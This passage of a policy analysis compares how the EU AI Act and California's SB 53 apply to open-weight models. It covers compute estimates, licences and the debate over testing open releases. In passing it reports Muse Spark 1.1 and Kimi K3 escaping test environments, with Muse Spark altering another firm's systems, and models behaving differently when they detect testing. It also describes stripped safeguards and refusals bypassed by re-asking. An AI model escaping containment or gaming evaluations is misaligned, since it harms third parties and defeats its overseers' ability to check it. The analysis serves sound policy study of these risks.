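OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon's comparison includes no newer open-weight model from OpenAI. The model card lists 5.1 billion active parameters and 2.1 million chip-hours of training on Nvidia H100s. That comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak 16-bit speed, or 7.5 × 10^24 at full speed, both below the EU threshold. If the hours leave out synthetic data generation, that generation would have to have used several times 10^24 FLOP to bring the total up to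 the threshold.

The Apertus calculation needs the least guesswork. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens for the first version and about 2 trillion more for version 1.5. The same developer did both rounds of training, so both count, and the total is 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion, or 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which would have to use as much compute as training on almost 7 trillion more tokens to bring the total to the threshold. A smaller version, with 8 billion parameters and 19 trillion tokens, used about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so both models are well above the Commission's line for general-purpose models.

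| Model | Developer's home | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 104 billion | 15.5 to 36 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25, plus later training | 16 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 49 billion | 15.5 to 36 trillion (assumed) | 4.6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 34 trillion |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 55 billion | 15.5 to 36 trillion (assumed) | 5.1 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 30 trillion |
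| Mistral Large 4 | France | Not found | Not found | Unknown | Unknown |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 5.1 billion | Not found | About 3.7 × 10^24, from chip-hours | 327 trillion |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 24 trillion |

### Checking the licences

Moonshot's model card lists Kimi K3 under the Kimi K3 License. This licence fails the EU's open-source test because it requires larger hosting companies to get a separate agreement. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* called the licence a modified MIT licence, but that was the name of K2's licence. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that K3.1 Pro is on Hugging Face. If K3.1 Pro has the same terms as K3, it doesn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, even if its compute turns out to be below the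 threshold.

Ergo's licence has almost the same clause, with the same $20 million revenue threshold for companies that offer the model to others through an API. KIberblick concludes that the licence is more generous than its name suggests but isn't open source. Amazon doesn't claim that it is, and labels the licence "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license" on its *LICENSE.md* page.

Amazon must therefore provide the full documentation to the AI Office and to companies that build on Ergo, even if Ergo is an ordinary model. It also needs an authorised representative in the EU. Under the licence, users in the European Economic Area contract with Amazon Media EU, a Luxembourg company. Amazon could appoint that company as its representative, but being the contracting party doesn't automatically give it that role.

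The licence also includes a use policy. Amazon states that it didn't design or test Ergo for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants, and leaves the risk with anyone who builds such a product. This may discourage a company from using Ergo to score exams, but Amazon must still supply documentation. The policy forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. One day after the release, KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face.

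Chae and colleagues found that DeepSeek released its distilled models under the MIT licence, subject to the terms of the models they started from, and its other models under its own licence, which has an attached list of use restrictions. If V4 Pro has an MIT licence and was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, it should qualify for the relief. If it uses DeepSeek's own licence, each restriction would have to pass the Commission's safety test.

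OpenAI and the Apertus developers both chose Apache 2.0, which qualifies for the exemption, and both added a use policy. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy has little force alongside Apache 2.0, because the licence grants broad rights unconditionally, doesn't require users to accept it and lists all the conditions for redistributing the work. The policy's weakness helps the case for the exemption, because users' rights under the licence stay intact.

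Apertus is a slightly harder case. People who download it from Hugging Face must first agree to the use policy, and the site records their agreement. Chae and colleagues explain that a policy usually becomes binding through recorded consent, so Apertus's policy is more likely to be binding than OpenAI's. But a binding policy is more likely to count as a restriction on use. The developers also use the download gate to send updates to people who run the model, and the Commission allows developers to require personal data only for limited purposes such as security. Apertus probably still qualifies if its policy is confined to safety and the developers make no commercial use of the data.

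### The results

Amazon and OpenAI have revenues far above California's $500 million threshold. We found no reliable revenue figures for Moonshot, DeepSeek or Mistral. Public institutions develop Apertus and release it for free. Revenue makes no difference under SB 53 for developers with no model trained on more than 10^26 operations.

| Model | EU open-source exemption | EU systemic-risk model | Developer's SB 53 tier | Deciding fact |
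|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | No, if K3's licence still applies | Probably yes | None known | K3 was at or near 10^25 before the extra training |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Uncertain | Uncertain | None known | Whether training used more than 34 trillion tokens, and which licence applies |
| Amazon Ergo | No | Uncertain | Large, if Amazon has begun training any model above 10^26 | Hosting companies need a contract; 30 trillion tokens would reach the EU threshold |
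| Mistral Large 4 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably none | Its size, token count and licence |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | No | Large, because of closed models | Apache licence and 2.1 million chip-hours |
| Apertus 1.5 | Probably yes | No | None | Apache licence and 17 trillion tokens |

The uncertainty is mostly on the public's side, since each developer has the records to calculate its own training compute. Any developer over the EU threshold should already have notified the Commission. Publishing the number of training tokens for Kimi, DeepSeek and Ergo would remove much of the doubt about them.

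Kimi K3.1 Pro may be in the EU's strictest category while its developer, Moonshot, has no duties under California's SB 53. A closed model trained with the same compute by a Californian start-up would be treated the same way, because the difference does not depend on where the developer is based or whether it publishes the weights.

### When the company is covered but the model isn't

In *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (2025), Shen and Lim counted three models above California's compute threshold, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI is therefore a large frontier developer and has all the company-wide duties of that tier.

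None of this makes gpt-oss-120b a frontier model. If OpenAI released it today, SB 53 wouldn't require a transparency report. The law's incident-reporting duty also covers only frontier models. Although OpenAI is one of the companies SB 53 covers most fully, it wouldn't have to report an attack in which someone used an altered copy of gpt-oss to kill a hundred people.

Amazon's position is less clear. It meets the revenue threshold, but it is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Ergo alone wouldn't make Amazon one, because the model's main training run would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. If Amazon has started a run above that level for a closed model, it has the company-wide duties but still doesn't have to publish a transparency report for Ergo.

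The EU assesses each model separately, so OpenAI's strongest closed models can have systemic-risk status while gpt-oss gets the open-source relief. OpenAI still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data for gpt-oss. It released the model three days after the EU's rules for models began to apply, so gpt-oss doesn't get the extra time given to older models.

### Looking for a downloadable model above 10^26

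No downloadable model is known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, California's threshold. The most likely candidate would be Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates is above that threshold. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would publish Grok-3's weights in about six months, but the search found no sign that it had. xAI has released the weights of other Grok models, including Grok-2. Grok-2 is above the EU threshold, but no estimate puts it above California's.

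Releasing Grok-3's weights would make a model trained with more than 10^26 operations publicly available, but it might not trigger a transparency report under SB 53. xAI first offered the model before SB 53 became law, so unless it substantially changed Grok-3 before releasing the weights, it could argue that the release didn't require a report.

K3 was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Its main training run would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. K3.1 Pro could reach that total only through later training. If K3 used 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the later training would have to be more than three times as large as the original run. That is conceivable, since Cursor says it did about three times as much training on Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot had.

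However, Moonshot probably didn't have enough chips to add the missing 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3, and adding that much compute in that time would have taken about 18,000 H100s running nonstop at half of peak speed. 华尔街见闻 guesses that Moonshot has several thousand chips of that class, although it doesn't give an upper limit. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Other Chinese developers of open-weight models have the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined.

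Meta is harder to rule out. It has the money for a training run above 10^26 operations, and Amazon's comparison lists Meta's Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model. The search found no compute figure for it. Muse Spark Open scored well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on most of Amazon's tests, but that doesn't prove it was trained with little compute.

A model can be strong without crossing California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. On Amazon's private software-engineering test, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks, compared with 55.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both closed models of the previous generation. Amazon designed the test, so its own model may have had an advantage. Even so, the absence of downloadable models above the threshold is better evidence that recent training is efficient than that downloadable models are safe.

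### What the Apertus developers published

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the Apertus project with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. They prepared EU documents even though they might not have to comply with the EU Act, since public universities could argue that giving away research isn't a commercial activity.

The Apertus team released the first version in September 2025 with transparency documents that follow the EU's template. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues also publicly list all the training datasets, with their versions and licences, and make the datasets available for download. This goes well beyond the training-data summary that the Act requires, because outsiders can check the description against the data.

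For copyright, the developers follow the machine-readable notices that websites use to refuse data collection. If a site opts out now, they also remove its pages from web copies that others collected years earlier. They exclude material under restrictive licences, and they trained the first version in a way that made it less likely to repeat its sources word for word.

The Apertus team also published much of the information that the exemption allows it to withhold. Its technical report covers the architecture, training methods, test results, computing infrastructure and energy use. An appendix describes manual pre-release tests on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. A company building an exam-scoring tool on Apertus would therefore have far more information about the model than the exemption guarantees.

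Apertus shows that an open developer can meet the EU's remaining duties without a large company's revenue. It is a less convincing example for a very small laboratory, because more than a hundred people contributed to version 1.5 and they had a national supercomputer. They had also planned for openness from the start. A developer that never recorded where its data came from couldn't produce the same documents afterwards at a reasonable cost.

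Training only on permitted data may also reduce a model's performance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights. They don't say how much of the gap comes from the data restriction and how much from having less computing power, so it is hard to tell how much performance a company like Moonshot would lose by following their example.

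## Whether open-weight releases should be exempt, treated alike or held to more

The EU excuses some open-source models from paperwork but gives the most powerful ones the same safety duties as closed models. California treats open and closed models alike. Lawmakers could have gone further in either direction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions both special requirements for some open-weight models, such as more rigorous testing before release, and special exemptions, such as from reporting to regulators.

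Few people on any side deny that someone can misuse published weights. *Responsibility follows control*, which firmly supports open weights, argues that the real disagreement is about how dangerous a model must be before limits on its release are justified, and whether such limits would make people safer or just give the biggest laboratories more power.

### Whether openness earns an exemption

The broadest recent defence of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July with more than 200 signatories. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, create competition among chip and cloud companies as well as model developers, and free customers from relying on one supplier. On safety, they say closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers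 can examine an open model and fix its flaws.

The letter's signatories, who include OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and don't ask for an exemption from either law. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which could mean anything from a ban to a testing requirement. Two days before OpenAI signed, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the company was warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

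Access matters even more outside rich countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. For most other countries, adapting a downloaded model is the only realistic way to have AI they control.

Supporters of an exemption also argue that legal duties most burden developers without compliance staff. That is a good reason for the relief both laws already give, but a weaker reason to extend that relief to the most powerful models. At the prices California's legislators assumed in 2024, training a model using 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million. A developer that can spend that much on computing can usually afford to document what it did.

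The argument from scrutiny has a larger gap. Outsiders can test published weights, but they can't see the developer's own risk assessment or training data in them. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released Llama 4 without publicly assessing it against its own safety framework. Anyone who wanted to know whether the model could help with a weapon had to run the tests themselves, after it was available to everyone. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) conclude more generally in *Open-Access AI* that open weights aren't the cure-all for accountability that their advocates claim.

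The US government's voluntary review of new models comes closest to a full exemption. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review excludes open-weight models made by American companies. MacCarthy thinks it also excludes Chinese ones. The White House has no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. Safe harbors usually protect anyone who meets certain conditions from liability. In California, such protection would matter more for ordinary negligence claims than for SB 53, which doesn't make developers liable for harm their models cause.

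### The same duties for the same capability

MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision and shouldn't change a developer's duty to reduce its model's risks. His main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which MacCarthy thinks is no reason to test it less rigorously. He adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

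These examples suit his argument because the models misbehaved without anyone intending it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open weights because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The release method does matter for deliberate misuse, since only the developer of a closed model can cut off a user.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also supports equal treatment. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he opposed a ban on open-weight models and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wants the tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if testing delayed competing open models, but its own releases would have to pass the same tests.

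The strongest objection to identical rules is that they can burden open developers more. Amodei said in June that governments should have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. A government can reverse the release of a closed model, but it can only block the release of an open one beforehand. A cautious regulator would therefore want more evidence before approving the open model, even under the same rule.

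Tse and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Lab. For intermediate-risk models, the framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing deployment. A closed developer could release such a model with those controls, while an open developer would have to find other safeguards, release the model in stages or keep the weights private.

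That difference is fair when the duty is to keep risk at an acceptable level. The developer chose to give up the controls, so it should have to make the model safe in some other way. The difference is harder to defend when a duty makes sense only for a company that runs the model. An order to recall downloaded copies adds legal risk for the developer without making anyone much safer. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it requires developers to publish and report, but the EU's provisions on monitoring and recall would be clearer if they required only what the developer can do.

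### Heavier testing before an irreversible release

People who want stricter rules for open weights point out that a mistake in releasing them is permanent. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for open releases. Their view has some credibility because Z.ai, which helped write their framework, publishes its own models' weights.

They judge a release by four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Open release increases the risk from the first two. The model reaches everyone from casual users to well-funded groups, and one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and repost it for people who couldn't have done so themselves. The fourth can favour openness, because defenders can download the model too.

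A rule that treats all developers equally can still demand more of those who release open weights. If a law required every developer to show that its model was acceptably safe in the form people would receive it, an open-weight developer would have to test versions with the safeguards removed, while a closed developer could rely on its filters. The EU's Code of Practice already works roughly this way. The remaining dispute is whether open releases should need something extra, such as a wider safety margin or official permission.

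Requiring government approval to release model weights would be legally awkward in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. SB 53 doesn't require approval to publish a model, but a stricter Californian law that let the state block releases would invite a First Amendment challenge.

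### Marginal risk

Opponents of stricter testing often argue that a new release adds little to what people can already get. The danger a release adds is called its marginal risk. If a free model already gives good advice on breaking into computer networks, a second model of the same ability adds little risk.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 gave this argument some support. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that rival open-weight models did about as well.

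The answer depends on what the developer compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency and warns that a shifting baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk.

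Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth of its previous level. Each release looks only slightly riskier than the last, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times as high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to decide on open-weight releases by comparing them with earlier ones.

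GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a company that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's can add to the total harm even if the two models are equally capable. If one company lowers its standards, many others could also do so at once.

SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information comes close to setting a baseline without AI, because it doesn't count other foundation models as a public source. The EU's Code lets signatories compare a model with existing ones, but it limits how far the baseline can shift by restricting which models they can use for comparison.

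Marginal risk is a good reason to apply lighter rules to a model that is clearly less capable than others already available, but it doesn't justify lighter rules for an open-weight model that would be the first to offer a dangerous ability to everyone.

### Whether restrictions push use out of sight

Gomes argues more broadly against restriction. He expects that if governments limit access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall much.

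His evidence is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples show people evading bans on things that already exist, not what happens when a developer has to test a model before publishing it or decides not to publish it. Weights that stay on the developer's servers can't be smuggled unless someone steals them first.

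The argument works better against bans on using models that are already public. Amodei opposes such bans for a similar reason, that they would stop legitimate American businesses but not criminals. The argument is also right that if stricter testing led Western developers to publish fewer models, some users would switch to foreign models that had been tested less. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, including foreign ones, and seek an agreement with China. The sales condition is a reasonable answer for companies that want American customers, but not for a laboratory that gives its weights away and sells nothing in the United States.

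Gomes includes testing before release among the safeguards he recommends, but his main proposal is to build controls into AI chips, including a signed record of every large training run. The record would help regulators check the compute figures that both laws depend on. But chips already in use would lack the feature for years, and manufacturers would have to agree to add it.

### Graded proposals

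Several proposals vary the duties with the risk instead of applying one rule to all open-weight releases. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish most models freely but require stronger evidence of safety as capabilities grow. Only verified researchers could download models that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, much as UK Biobank and other medical databases restrict access to patient data. Other users could experiment in controlled environments without getting the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes the same case and suggests that some weights might be available only for approved uses. Some future models might be too dangerous to publish under any conditions.

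Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should hold back red ones. They assess a model both with its safeguards intact and with them removed to decide its zone. Separately, they match the amount of testing to how the model compares with the most capable closed models. A model ahead of them would get outside audits and the most intensive evaluation, one level with them would get standard evaluations, and one well behind would get lighter checks.

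Measuring distance from the frontier has the same weakness as marginal risk. As closed models improve, a given ability needs less testing under this measure, although it is no less dangerous. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and recommend reviewing the thresholds regularly.

| Proposal | Change to the EU Act | Change to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption for open weights | Excuse open systemic-risk models from the safety duties | Add an exemption, which no known downloadable model would need today |
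| Same mandatory testing for all capable models | Add official approval before release; safety testing is already required | Add a testing duty and a power to block releases |
| Testing matched to distance from the closed frontier | Vary the depth of testing among systemic-risk models | Add a testing duty and a measure of capability |
| Access matched to assessed risk | Decide who may download each model, and stop penalising cautious releases | Require set release tiers, which each developer can now choose for itself |

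The EU's open-source rules currently discourage developers from limiting a model to researchers as a precaution. A developer that does this loses the documentation relief, because the Commission doesn't accept research-only licences as open source, but it could keep the relief by publishing the same model to everyone under Apache 2.0. This affects only models without systemic-risk status, so the stakes are usually low, but a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still have dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the relief to developers that restrict access for documented safety reasons.

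### How much harm open models add

Nobody has a good measure of the harm that open-weight models add. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse had occurred, but warned against taking this as proof of safety.

The best recent evidence is about what the models can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai had released the model in stages after safety evaluations, but that process didn't stop a model with this ability from being published.

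Price also matters. In AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. The same run with the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19. Safeguards hardly interfered, and although DeepSeek's model occasionally refused other cybersecurity tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that an attack on a well-protected company would work.

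These results show that a capable attacker could use open models cheaply, but not how many attackers have done so or how many would otherwise have used a closed model. Closed models can write the same attacks, but their operators have a chance to notice the misuse.

The signatories of the Microsoft letter argue that defenders need equally capable models to find and fix weaknesses. This argument is plausible in cybersecurity, where a fix can reach millions of computers within days, although the Firefox result shows how much damage is possible in that time. Amodei doubts that the argument holds in biology, where someone might make a virus quickly but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If he is right, the law should not apply a single rule to all open-weight releases, and should be much more cautious about biological abilities than about most others.

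### Whether thresholds can follow capability

Equal, stricter and graded rules all require a way to identify dangerous models, and training compute is a poor one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Models that size can stay below both laws' thresholds while doing what only the largest models could do a year earlier.

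Testing for capability directly would be better in principle, but the available tests don't always measure the right capability. Özcan and colleagues see a sign of inconsistent standards in the fact that Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025, was free to download. They may be right, but a model can do better on general benchmarks and still be worse at biology, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was as dangerous.

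Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as Tse and colleagues note, which can make them look safer than they are. Developers need to know before training whether a law will apply to them, and they can't learn that from a capability test. The EU's combination of a compute threshold with the power to designate individual models is a reasonable compromise, provided the AI Office has the staff to test models below the threshold. California has no power to designate individual models, so SB 53 doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than its threshold.
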